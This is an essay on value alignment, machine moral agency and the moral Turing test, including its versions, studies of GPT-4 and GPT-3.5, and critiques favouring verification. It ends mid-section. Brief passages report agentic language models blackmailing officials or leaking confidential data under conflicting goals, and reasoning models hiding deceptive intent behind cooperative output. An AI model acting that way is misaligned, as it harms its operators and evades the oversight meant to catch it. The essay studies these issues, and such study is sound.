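# Value alignment, moral agency and the rejection of the moral Turing test

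## What alignment research and moral-agency research each try to achieve

Value alignment research aims to make machines act in accordance with human values. Its researchers, most of whom work in artificial intelligence (AI), try to decide which values a system should follow, build or train the system to follow them, and check whether it does. Researchers who study moral agency, more of whom are philosophers, ask what would make a machine a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and, on fuller accounts, one that others can hold responsible for its actions. Both groups want machines that behave well around people, and they often use each other's vocabulary, but they do not always count the same machine as a success.

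*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) presents a simulated case built for testing AI agents. A company instructs its technical-support agent to recommend an upgrade when a customer's plan does not match the customer's needs. The customer in this case is elderly and confused, and has already declined the upgrade because of the cost. In one version, the company also tells the agent never to apply this instruction to vulnerable customers. If the agent then makes no sales pitch, it has met the goal of alignment research, and nobody has to find out whether it had any concern for the customer.

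Alignment failures can be much more serious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) autonomy and conflicting goals, for instance by having the company change direction. In some cases, models from every developer in the tests blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material to competitors. The same models score well on ordinary evaluations of safety and judgement.

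The easiest examples of successful moral agency to find are human. On almost any account, a nurse is a moral agent if they respect a patient's refusal of medicine because the decision is the patient's to make, and can defend their own choice to do so and take the blame if it was wrong. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who helped found the study of moral machines, asked in a talk for the Carnegie Council what a care robot should do when an elderly person at home rejects the medicine it brings. The robot would succeed as a moral agent if it recognized the refusal as a moral matter, weighed the person's health against their right to decide, and acted on the result, but not if it merely followed a fixed rule that happened to give the right answer.

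Libert and colleagues gave nine leading models three moral dilemmas, including the elderly customer case without the clarifying instruction. They wrote each dilemma in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same, and ran each wording 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. With the stakes held constant, rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas. If a model's choice depends on phrasing, the moral features of the situation did not produce it.

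### Human values and the operator's wishes

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description of alignment as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Intentions and values are different targets, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes several that a designer might choose. A system could do what its user literally instructs, what the user means by the instruction, what the user's behaviour reveals they prefer, or what values recommend.

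Few researchers want AI to follow instructions with extreme literalness, but aligning it with people's intentions also has problems. Intentions can be irrational or misinformed, and *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) notes, in a table based on Gabriel's work, that they can also be harmful or unethical. Preferences are little better as a target, since people sometimes prefer things that harm them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) adds that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. Aligning AI with a society's values requires principles that people who disagree could accept, and no operator can supply those alone.

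Another of Libert and colleagues' dilemmas shows how the two targets come apart. An environmental-monitoring agent detects a chemical leak. The company that deployed it has told it to hold off until a legal review, while the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a spill. The researchers raised the possible harm by steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. An agent that waits does what its operator asked at every step. Whether waiting accords with human values is a separate question, and "yes" becomes harder to defend as the harm grows. (It is not an easy question even so. There are good reasons for not wanting a machine to override its instructions on partial evidence, and Libert and colleagues treat both courses as defensible.)

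Value alignment is therefore broader than obedience, but the operator's intention still matters. Gabriel points out that a system may need to understand values well just to carry out an intention such as "do what is best for everyone".

How much broader is disputed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning and that authors often leave "values" undefined. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) define a value as a concept or judgement, which individuals and society settle, about what someone or something morally ought to do. They argue that full alignment with values is impossible because someone has to choose the values, the chosen values may conflict, values change over time, and engineers may fail to encode them in all their complexity.

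"Misalignment" has the same problem. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), some authors use it for any departure from a specified target, harmful or not, and others use it for harmful outcomes. The paper recommends setting the target in advance, which seems right for anyone testing a system, because without a prior target any bad result can be called misalignment after the fact. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) extends the term to robots that do the correct thing for the wrong internal reasons. This makes reasons for action, the usual subject of moral-agency research, part of the definition of alignment.

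### Degrees of moral agency

The term "moral agency" also has several meanings. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls it a "slippery concept" and shows that philosophers have used it for being subject to moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters, and being answerable to others. A being could have some of these features without the rest. Semler defines a moral agent as a being that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions.

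Other definitions of moral agency are much broader. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), count any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, argues that value alignment requires AI to tell right from wrong, and that agents built on language models should therefore count as moral agents. This conclusion does not follow, because an agent can be given a task that requires an ability it lacks.

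Graded scales avoid the all-or-nothing question, and two of them have become standard. The philosopher James Moor set out four kinds of ethical agent, which Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, explains with everyday examples:

- An *ethical impact agent* has actions with ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine has to give out the right amount of money, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near.
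- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in varied situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's illustration comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime example.

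The important step is from implicit to explicit agency. An implicit agent acts according to ethics, whereas an explicit agent, in Moor's phrase, acts "from ethics". Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit agents, since full agency might never come and implicit agency was not enough. He thought an explicit agent could lack consciousness, just as a chess program lacks it and still plays well because it receives the relevant information and processes it properly. He also did not think that competence settles who should decide. A person could reasonably prefer to choose their own next meal even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it for them.

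Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen built their scale on two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. An article in *Yale Scientific* explains that autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, while ethical sensitivity concerns the inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace, though temperature is hardly a moral input. *Operational morality* is at the low end of the scale, where designers more or less know the situations a system will meet and program its responses in advance. *Functional morality* becomes necessary when systems enter open settings where designers can no longer predict what they will do, so the system itself must assess what is morally at stake. *Full moral agency* is the human level.

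In his talk, Wallach placed the systems of the time at the operational level. Vishwanath and Slavkovik think modern AI can show some functional morality, and they give the example of a self-driving car that assesses dangers and calculates routes. That reading is generous, because detecting an obstacle is not obviously the same as perceiving that something morally important is at stake.

The two scales are similar enough to support a simpler distinction. *Thin* moral agency is moral competence alone, meaning the ability to notice what matters morally, weigh it, act on it and justify the act, whatever the agent's status. Moor's explicit agents have it, and so do the more capable of Wallach and Allen's functional agents. *Thick* moral agency adds responsibility and, on some accounts, consciousness, and sits at the top of both scales. The cash machine has neither kind, even if it pays out reliably.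 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines moral competence as the capacity to evaluate morally relevant considerations, and moral agency as acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility.

Researchers disagree about whether thick agency requires consciousness. Van Lier and colleagues cite Kenneth Himma's argument that building a moral agent would mean building something like artificial consciousness, but Semler argues that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are all possible without consciousness.

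Thin agency has its own difficulty because competence is easy to confuse with good output. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, a definition that, taken literally, would include a cash machine. The paper's tests are stricter, since they measure how well a model identifies and weighs the morally relevant features of a case. Libert and colleagues, following work by Haas and others, call the production of acceptable outputs moral *performance* and reserve *competence* for the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons.

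### Two fields with overlapping names

Research on moral machines developed under the name "machine ethics". Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace it to work by Michael and Susan Anderson in the 2000s and to Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*. They trace alignment further back, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is acting, they had better be certain its purpose matches theirs.

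According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, machine ethicists draw on moral philosophy to try to give machines the ability to make ethical decisions. Some use theories that judge acts by their consequences, and others use theories of duty or virtue. Alignment researchers want AI to match shared human values and rely more on political philosophy, which offers ways to choose principles when people disagree. But moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory for machine ethicists to implement, and a consensus of human values can leave groups out and become outdated as values change. Vishwanath and Slavkovik conclude that neither field is closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour from AI.

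They also find that people often use the two names interchangeably, and their own paper describes the goal of alignment in two different ways. In the abstract, the goal is to make AI agents behave as humans intend, while in the comparison table it is alignment with shared human values. Gabriel treats these as separate targets. They also note that functional morality lets machine ethicists build their agents without settling whether a machine can really be a moral agent. Much of machine ethics therefore aims for thin agency, and is closer to alignment than the phrase "moral agent" suggests.

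The people in the two fields did not always know this. Wallach recalls first hearing the computer scientist Stuart Russell use the term "value alignment" for the idea that machines could learn human values by observing human behaviour. Wallach told him that it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics, in which the machine learns morality instead of being given rules. Wallach says Russell had no idea what this meant. The two later set up a joint project and a series of workshops.

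### The moral Turing test and Estrada's puzzle

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence into a moral Turing test. A machine passes if interrogators cannot tell it from a human in conversation about morality, and passing is supposed to suggest some degree of moral agency.

Many philosophers reject the moral Turing test. Some reject it weakly, holding only that passing is not enough to show moral agency, while others reject it strongly, holding that no version of the test can serve as a moral criterion because imitation itself is the problem. Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, observed that strong rejections "sit awkwardly" in the literature beside large research programmes into the constraints on alignment, because the test is itself about a kind of alignment. A machine that behaves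 indistinguishably from a human is aligned with human behaviour, which includes moral behaviour. So an argument that imitation cannot make a machine moral looks like a result about the limits of alignment, and one would expect philosophers who make that argument to treat it as such.

Estrada's example is a pair of papers. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz (2016) rejected the moral Turing test, arguing that its reliance on imitation opens "an unbridgeable gulf between its method and its goal". Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) then worked out constraints on the use of machine learning for value alignment. Estrada finds no strong connection between the two discussions, but one pair of papers by overlapping authors is slim evidence about a whole literature. The authors may also have seen two different problems and been right to treat them separately.

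Whether they were right depends on how the two aims are related, and the sources disagree about this. Estrada holds that the goals are separate, since people worried about alignment need not care whether a machine is a genuine moral agent. Van Lier and colleagues list creating artificial moral agents as one of two possible routes to alignment, although they doubt that it would work. Could someone succeed at alignment without a theory of moral agency? And if imitation is the wrong foundation for a test of morality, what does that imply for alignment methods that also learn from what people say and do?

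## How the moral Turing test works and how language models have done on it

The case against basing a moral test on imitation depends partly on what the machine has to imitate. Allen, Varner and Zinser described more than one version of the moral Turing test, and a machine can pass one version and fail another.

In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen recalls how the article came about. A leading AI researcher had put the problem of making machines behave ethically on a list of topics where philosophers could help, and an AI journal had just invited Allen to write something. He was a philosopher of science and mind, so he brought in Varner, an ethicist. Allen first asked the technical question of whether a computer could work through an ethical theory such as Immanuel Kant's, which rests on duties, or Jeremy Bentham's, which judges acts by the pleasure and pain they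 cause.

Anyone who builds a machine meant to act morally needs a way to tell whether it works, but the result can depend on the choice of ethical theory. Kant and Bentham disagree about hard cases, so a machine can do well by one's standard and badly by the other's. Turing faced a similar difficulty with the question of whether machines can think, and replaced the question with a conversational test. Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested doing the same for morality, to bypass disagreements about ethical standards. They proposed the idea tentatively and criticized it in the same article.

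### From conversation to conduct

In the first version, a human interrogator questions two hidden respondents, one human and one machine. Every question has to be about morality, which Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, give as the only change from Turing's arrangement. The interrogator then says which respondent is the machine. Guessing would be right half the time, so the machine passes if interrogators do no better than that, and by this criterion it counts as a moral agent. (Philosophers still argue about that last step. Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends a pass as sufficient.)

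In the moral Turing test, a machine's answers are compared with a human's, not marked right or wrong, so the test can be run without deciding between Kant's ethics and Bentham's. A machine can therefore defend a mistaken moral view and still pass, provided people defend the same view in much the same way.

The first difficulty the test's proposers saw is that a conversation favours giving reasons over acting well. How serious this is depends on the moral theory. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, point out that for Kant reasons are part of what makes an act moral, whereas a classical utilitarian such as Bentham looks only at consequences. A test that draws out reasons is therefore of some use to a Kantian but much less to a utilitarian. Common sense mostly supports the utilitarian here, since a person who returns lost wallets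 but cannot say why seems morally better than a fluent hypocrite. Thomas and Hussain note that one of them could sit at a laptop writing that it is good to help others, yet never help anybody.

So the proposers suggested a second version, in which the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The interrogator still has to pick out the machine.

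That fixes the first problem, but a machine could still fail the test by consistently behaving better than people do. Human carers get tired and snap at patients towards the end of a shift, so a machine that never did so would soon be recognizable.

Their answer was the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), which keeps the descriptions but changes the question. The interrogator says whether one agent acted less morally than the other, instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes unless it comes out as the less moral of the two, so a tie is enough.

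Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think a machine should have to do better than match people, because a machine that only matches them is as fallible as they are, and they believe it is reasonable to demand more of robots. On their reading, the comparative test should establish which agent is "unfailingly more moral" over a range of situations, and engineers could use it to assess the risks of a robot in a particular line of work. They accept that this tests only performance. They say that inner states may matter, but that performance is all anyone can use to judge either a person or a robot.

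The comparative version also brings back the moral disagreement that the test was supposed to bypass, this time among the judges. Saying which agent is less moral requires a moral standard, which merely spotting the machine does not, and a Kantian and a utilitarian may rank the same two agents differently.

Thomas and Hussain object that even the second version gives the judge words rather than deeds. This is a little unfair, because the words describe things the machine really did. But somebody has to write the description, and a person who writes that "the patient refused her medicine" has already done part of the moral task by noticing the refusal. A machine that needs others to do this for it lacks some of what this report has called moral competence.

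A total version of the test would remove the writer and have the machine act in the world. The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who ranks Turing tests in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. He separates the standard test, which a machine could take as a pen pal, from a robotic one in which it must also match everything people do with their senses and bodies. In a moral test of this kind, the machine would have to notice what is going on, decide in time and carry out its decision. On the need to decide in time, Allen remarks in the interview that no agent could compute all the consequences of an act, even with perfect information, and that moral agents therefore need dispositions to react acceptably without working everything out.

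This is by far the hardest version to run. The body would usually reveal that it is a robot, so the comparative question makes more sense here than the original one. It is also hard to know when to stop testing. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect that for any system designed for a limited setting, someone will always be able to find a case outside that setting where it fails.

### The refused medicine, three times over

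The care robot example from Wallach's talk shows how much the versions of the test differ. An elderly woman at home refuses the pill that the robot brings her each evening. Suppose that missing one dose will do her little harm, but missing a week could put her in hospital. Suppose also that the human in the comparison is an experienced carer.

In the conversational test, the interrogator asks the carer and the robot what they would do. The carer writes that she would try again after the news, and that you can't force people. The robot writes a balanced paragraph about the woman's right to refuse, the danger of repeated missed doses, whether she understands that danger, and when to call a nurse. The interrogator thinks the robot's answer is better, and concludes that a carer at the end of a working day didn't write it. If most interrogators identify the robot this way, it fails the test.

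For the comparative test, an observer writes down what the robot and the human each did on an evening when the woman refused her tablet. One agent asked why, learned that the tablets made her dizzy, let her skip the dose and told the nurse. The other left the tablet on the table and went home. The judges do not know that the first agent is the robot, and it passes because few of them will call it the less moral of the two.

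In the total version, the robot works in the flat for a month while judges watch. On most evenings it behaves as described. One evening the woman mumbles "later", half asleep, and the robot reports a refusal. On another, she is confused after a fall and says no, and the robot respects a decision she is in no state to make. A good carer would have seen at once that these evenings were different. The judges conclude that the robot did worse than a carer would have, so it fails because of mistakes that neither of the other tests would have revealed.

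A different robot could get the opposite results. Its makers have trained it to talk like carers, so when the interrogator asks about refusals, it writes that it would leave the tablet for now and try again later. Interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from the carer, so it passes the conversational test. But when the woman refuses her tablet that evening, the robot crushes it into her pudding without telling her. Most judges who read about this would probably call it less moral than leaving the tablet on the table, so the robot fails the comparative test.

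### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran versions of both the original and the comparative forms of the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. As far as they knew, nobody had tried out the test systematically before.

The researchers first asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same prompts and kept its first answer to each. Because GPT-4 wrote much longer answers than the students, they told it to stay under 600 characters. Its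 answers then averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. They also cut phrases such as "in my opinion" from both sets, since GPT-4 began almost every answer that way.

The researchers surveyed 299 adults, chosen to represent the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the responses of the 286 who passed their checks. In the first part, participants saw the two answers to each question side by side and unlabelled, and the researchers did not tell them that a computer had written any of the answers. Participants compared each pair on ten qualities, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could also state no preference. In the second part, they learned that a chatbot had written one answer in every pair and tried to identify it.

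Participants rated GPT-4 higher on seven of the ten qualities. They found its answers more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, agreed with them more, and thought their author was the better person. Their ratings did not differ reliably on compassion, emotion or bias. When the researchers asked who had written the answers, only seven participants guessed that a machine was involved, and more than half thought undergraduates had written them.

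GPT-4's lead over the student was consistent but not large. Over ten pairs, participants picked GPT-4 more often than the student by an average of about three picks for intelligence, two for agreement and just over one for virtue. This was easily enough to pass the comparative test, for which a draw would have been enough.

GPT-4 did worse at going unrecognized. Participants picked out the computer's answer about 71% of the time, and four in five of them were right on more than half the pairs. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. The rate varied by question, from 82% for an answer about trying on a shirt in a shop to 58% for one about setting a fire. The fire was the only case in which GPT-4 was not detected reliably, partly because the researchers were testing ten cases and so set a strict threshold for each, which 58% of 286 people fell just short of.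 With more participants, the same rate would have counted as a failure, so whether a machine meets the "no better than chance" standard depends partly on how many judges there are.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4's responses because they were better than the human ones, which is what the test's proposers had worried about. From a list of possible reasons, participants most often selected word choice and length, each chosen by about 70%. They made these selections after learning that a computer was involved, so these may be explanations they came up with afterwards.

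One finding counts slightly against the researchers' suggestion that the quality of GPT-4's answers gave it away. Its lead in quality was larger for the harmful acts than for the broken conventions, yet people identified it slightly less often on the harmful acts (70% against 73%). Ten pairs are too few to settle the matter. GPT-4's answers were also a quarter longer than the students', and length alone might explain much of people's success in identifying it.

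The experiment also differed from the tests that Allen, Varner and Zinser had described. Participants could not ask questions, and nobody told GPT-4 to pass for human. The lack of questions probably made GPT-4 harder to identify, since a conversation gives judges more chances to catch a machine, but the lack of an instruction to seem human probably made it easier. More importantly, the comparative test is about the two agents' actions, and GPT-4 had only commented on the behaviour of strangers. It passed a comparative test of moral commentary, which is closer to the conversational version than the name suggests.

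### What gave the models away

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked a model to write like a person. They used three kinds of scenarios, 60 in total, from earlier psychological research. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In the *impersonal* moral scenarios, the harm is indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In the *personal* ones, someone has to cause the harm directly, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

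Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered every scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. The researchers ran the models 30 times on each scenario. They then showed samples of the answers to 230 new participants, who judged about 45 answers each. Participants said whether a human or an AI had written each answer, and whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification. They knew from the start that some answers came from AI, and they earned five cents for each correct identification.

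Participants were right 64% of the time with the earlier version of the model (text-davinci-002) and 71% with the later one (text-davinci-003). The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 some human examples to imitate and had it rewrite the earlier version's answers to be shorter and include a few typing errors. Detection accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

Many of the clues that helped participants identify the models had little to do with morality. The models' answers were longer than people's, had fewer typing errors and used the first person less. They also tended to repeat the question, answering "Is it appropriate to...?" by first saying that it was or was not appropriate. Participants learned to treat "appropriate" as a sign of a machine, along with "additionally". After the rewriting, length and typing errors no longer helped participants, but use of the first person still did.

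Some clues did concern content. In the rewritten answers, words such as "save", "sacrificing" and "killing" pointed to a machine. Garcia and colleagues infer that the models leaned towards utilitarian reasoning, but they may be reading too much into vocabulary. The dilemmas are full of such words, and the researchers also report that the models, like the people, tended to reject the utilitarian choice in the hardest cases.

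As in the other experiment, people often preferred the machine's answers. They agreed more with the models than with humans on personal moral dilemmas, more with humans on questions with no moral content, and about equally with both on impersonal dilemmas. But they agreed less with an answer if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, though they also suggest that agreement could affect people's beliefs about who wrote an answer. A participant who agrees with an answer and dislikes the idea of agreeing with a machine may decide that a person wrote it.

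Telling participants who acted avoids that ambiguity. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), participants read about either a human or an AI that acted, or failed to act, in a dilemma. They gave the AI an average morality rating of 53 and the human 62 for the same conduct. They did not find the AI's choice any more wrong or any less permissible, so the lower rating looks like a judgement of the agent more than of the act. A comparative test can therefore give different results for the same behaviour if the judges can guess who did what. About seven in ten guesses in Aharoni and colleagues' second stage were right, so it was sensible to collect the ratings first.

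GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI has replaced both several times since, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models. Detection doesn't necessarily get harder as models improve. Of the two versions Garcia and colleagues tested, the later one was easier to detect, apparently because it was more pedantic. Training a model to be thorough and polite may make its answers both better and easier to recognize.

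Style can also affect how much moral standing people give a machine. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links cues such as emotional language, personal opinions and a confident tone to people's readiness to see a model as human-like, especially when the model gives moral advice. A developer can add all these cues without changing what the model advises.

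### Judgements of text

GPT-4 therefore passed a comparative test and failed an identification test on the same ten answers. The two results are consistent because participants judged which answers were better in one test and which were the computer's in the other. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 has any moral competence still has to decide which test is relevant, if either is.

GPT-4 beat the best answers from 68 students on an introductory course, a respectable result, but these were short written answers to questions most people find easy, such as whether armed robbery is wrong. Aharoni and colleagues suggest trying harder topics and using human authors trained in ethics.

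Another weakness is that the researchers kept only one GPT-4 answer to each question. In the experiments described earlier, Libert and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma could almost completely reverse a model's choices. A model with that fault could still write ten good paragraphs, and the participants would have had no way of noticing the fault. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) want evaluators to verify how a system reaches its decisions, partly for this sort of reason.

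The ratings also don't show that GPT-4's moral views were correct. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that moral dilemmas don't come with correct answers for scoring a machine. At best they show which outcomes people say they prefer, and the ratings similarly show which of two authors participants considered more virtuous. This is useful to someone who wants a model to give advice that people find acceptable, but it is indirect evidence of whether the advice is good, and it could mislead if people are easily impressed by a well-organized paragraph.

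Aharoni and colleagues were unconvinced that GPT-4 had moral intelligence. They noted that it could tell harmful acts from breaches of convention, but that criminal psychopaths can too. They worried about the participants, who had rated its answers as more trustworthy than the human ones and had almost never suspected that a machine wrote them until they were told.

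## The objections to the test and the replies to them

Aharoni and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 had moral intelligence even though it had passed a comparative test, but someone who shares that doubt can still find the test useful. Anyone who rejects the moral Turing test only weakly can keep it as one source of evidence or try to improve it. The strong rejection holds that the fault lies in imitation itself, and if that is right, improving the test would not fix it.

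Antipov (2025), a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, considers the test for use in bioethics and gives a weak rejection. He treats it as a practical tool for showing that a system is ethically safe, but not as proof, partly because a system may imitate without understanding and its programming may contain errors.

Arnold and Scheutz's rejection is harder to classify. They describe "an unbridgeable gulf" between the test's method and its goal, which is a strong rejection. The paper's summary on their laboratory's website makes the milder claim that the test is "insufficient for an ethical evaluation" of a system's behaviour. Not all of their arguments support the stronger claim.

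### What is wrong with imitation

The argument that depends most on imitation is about deception. A machine passes the conversational test when interrogators mistake it for a person, and it can deceive them to make this happen. If a machine should not be able to meet a moral criterion through deceit, then passing the test cannot be the criterion. Suppose an interrogator asks the care robot whether it has ever lied to its mother, and whether it regrets it. The robot can make up a mother and a regret, or it can admit that it never had a mother. Only the first answer helps it pass, so the robot would fail a test of morality because it was honest.

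Turing's defenders reply that he never meant to reward trickery. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces the complaint that the test encourages fooling people largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, and argues that it does not hold up on a close reading of Turing's 1950 paper. He says the same of three other common criticisms, but these do not include the criticism that imitation is a bad goal for AI, which is closer to Arnold and Scheutz's objection. Even if Gonçalves is right about Turing, a machine passes the conversational moral test only if people fail to recognize it as a machine, so it has to fool them.

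The comparative version avoids this difficulty because its judges are not trying to identify the machine, so a machine loses nothing by being honest. But the test is still vulnerable to a subtler kind of deception. *RogueAI* (2026) cites findings that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can encode deceptive intent in their internal representations while their output looks cooperative. Such a machine could behave well throughout a test, and judges comparing its actions with a carer's would see nothing wrong.

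This is one case of a more general objection, that the judges see only the machine's conduct, which can be good even when its reasoning is bad. Two care robots might both let the woman skip her tablet, one because it has checked that she understands what she is refusing, and the other because it stops whenever it hears the word "no". They would behave identically until an evening when she was confused, and judges who had seen only the earlier evenings would have no reason to prefer either. The objection does not require robots to have minds, only that the reasoning behind a robot's action today affects what it does tomorrow.

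Gerdes and Øhrstrøm point out that people also judge one another on performance, but this is only a partial answer. When a carer respects a refusal, observers can assume a good deal about how she came to do so, because she grew up among people and has a brain much like theirs. They cannot make the same assumptions about a machine, but they can inspect its internal workings, which they cannot do with the carer, so they have less need to rely on performance.

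Arnold and Scheutz also object that a machine's stated reasons need not lead to the matching act. People can also say one thing and do another, but in a person one mind produces both the speech and the act. A robot might have one program that writes explanations and another that moves its arm, with no connection between them. Its thoughtful paragraph about the right to refuse medicine would then be evidence about the first program only. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, similarly argues that a conversation can show at most that a computer convinces an observer of its ability to reason about morality, which is little evidence of how it acts. The comparative version is an improvement here too, since its judges read about actions.

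Their remaining objection is that people may reasonably demand more of a machine than of a person. If the test requires only human-level behaviour, a machine capable of behaving better can pass without doing so. A carer with eight patients forgets which of them was dizzy on Tuesday. A robot with a perfect record of every visit has no such excuse, yet it could ignore the record as often as she forgets and still pass. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also demand more of machines, but they keep the test and raise the pass mark. That seems to be the right response, because it corrects the fault without giving up the comparison.

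### One failure against many successes

Arnold and Scheutz also claim that moral evidence is more fragile than evidence that a machine thinks. Evidence of thinking accumulates over a conversation, and a silly answer near the end does not cancel the good ones, whereas one moral failure can undo all the evidence that came before. If a carer has been kind to her patients for ten years and a colleague then discovers that she has been stealing from them, her kindness looks different, because it may have been a way to get the keys.

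Rare failures are also hard to rule out by watching a robot. If it handles 300 refusals, picked at random from those it will meet, without a mistake, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that it goes wrong in fewer than 1% of such cases. A company with 1,000 of these robots, each meeting one refusal a day, could still see nearly ten mistakes daily.

The claim about single failures needs some qualification. A nurse who once snaps at a patient has not shown that she was never a moral agent. If anything, she has shown that she is one, since only a moral agent can deserve blame for doing wrong. Her failure does weaken the evidence that she is reliable or means well, but how much depends on the failure. Theft suggests a bad motive, whereas a wrong dose at the end of a double shift suggests tiredness. With a machine, observers may be unable to tell a bad goal from a slip unless they can examine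 its reasoning.

Arnold and Scheutz argue that neither the comparative test nor the total version solves the problem, because judges still compare the machine's outward performance with a person's, as in the original test, without seeing its reasoning. A month in the flat gives them more performance to observe, but the robot that stops at the word "no" may get through the month without meeting a case that exposes it.

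This is a good reason to think that passing is never enough, but less clearly a reason to blame imitation. In the comparative test, a machine does not have to resemble a person and can pass by behaving differently and better. The objection to that version is that evaluators judge the machine only from the outside, and they could meet it by inspecting the machine's reasoning as well as comparing its conduct. The strong rejection therefore looks convincing for the conversational test and much less so for the comparative one.

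### Verification

Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, which means checking how a system reaches its decisions as well as what it does. Designers have to build the system so that others can follow its reasoning and so that it explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions. Evaluators then inspect the whole process from perception to action.

For the care robot, on the evening when the woman is confused after a fall and says no, they might check:

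- whether its sensors picked up the word and the signs of confusion;
- whether it classed what she said as a refusal, and registered that she might not understand it;
- which norms it applied, such as one about respecting refusals and another about people who cannot judge for themselves;
- how it ranked those norms when they conflicted;
- whether its arm then did what the decision required.

If the robot wrongly accepts the refusal, the evaluators can find the step that failed, and the robot's makers can fix it. A judge in the moral Turing test would know only that a carer had done better.

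Counterfactual questions are an important part of the method. Evaluators can ask what the system would have done if the woman had been alert, if missing one dose could have killed her, or if her son had been the one who refused, without waiting for these cases to occur. The answers also distinguish the two robots that behaved identically, because her confusion affects the decision of only one of them.

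Evaluators have to inspect the same reasoning that produces the act. If the robot decides in one way and then composes a plausible explanation, evaluators cannot verify anything from that explanation, and the gap between stated reasons and acts returns. Arnold and Scheutz therefore ask for reasoning that reliably prefigures what the system does.

They still allow behavioural tests as a supplement. This is sensible, because a system can reason perfectly from a faulty sensor reading, and watching it work may be the quickest way to discover the fault.

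They also concede that verification becomes difficult as systems get larger. If thirty yes-or-no features of a situation could matter to a decision, there are more than a billion combinations, too many to check one by one. Unless evaluators can prove something about the program in general, they have to draw conclusions from a sample of cases, as judges in the moral Turing test do, although the evaluators know much more about each case than the judges.

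In 2016, people who wrote about artificial moral agents often assumed that these systems would have transparent designs and readable rules. A large language model has no readable list of norms. To verify such a model in Arnold and Scheutz's sense, evaluators would first need to find out what inside it functions as its norms. Anyone checking the model's alignment faces the same problem.

Even a complete verification could show that a robot follows its norms without showing that the norms are good. Nobody requires such verification of people, and Estrada, who wants people to judge machines by the standards they use for one another, resists requiring it of machines.

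### Whether a computer knows what matters

Stahl expected computers to fail the moral Turing test because they do not grasp the meaning of what they process.

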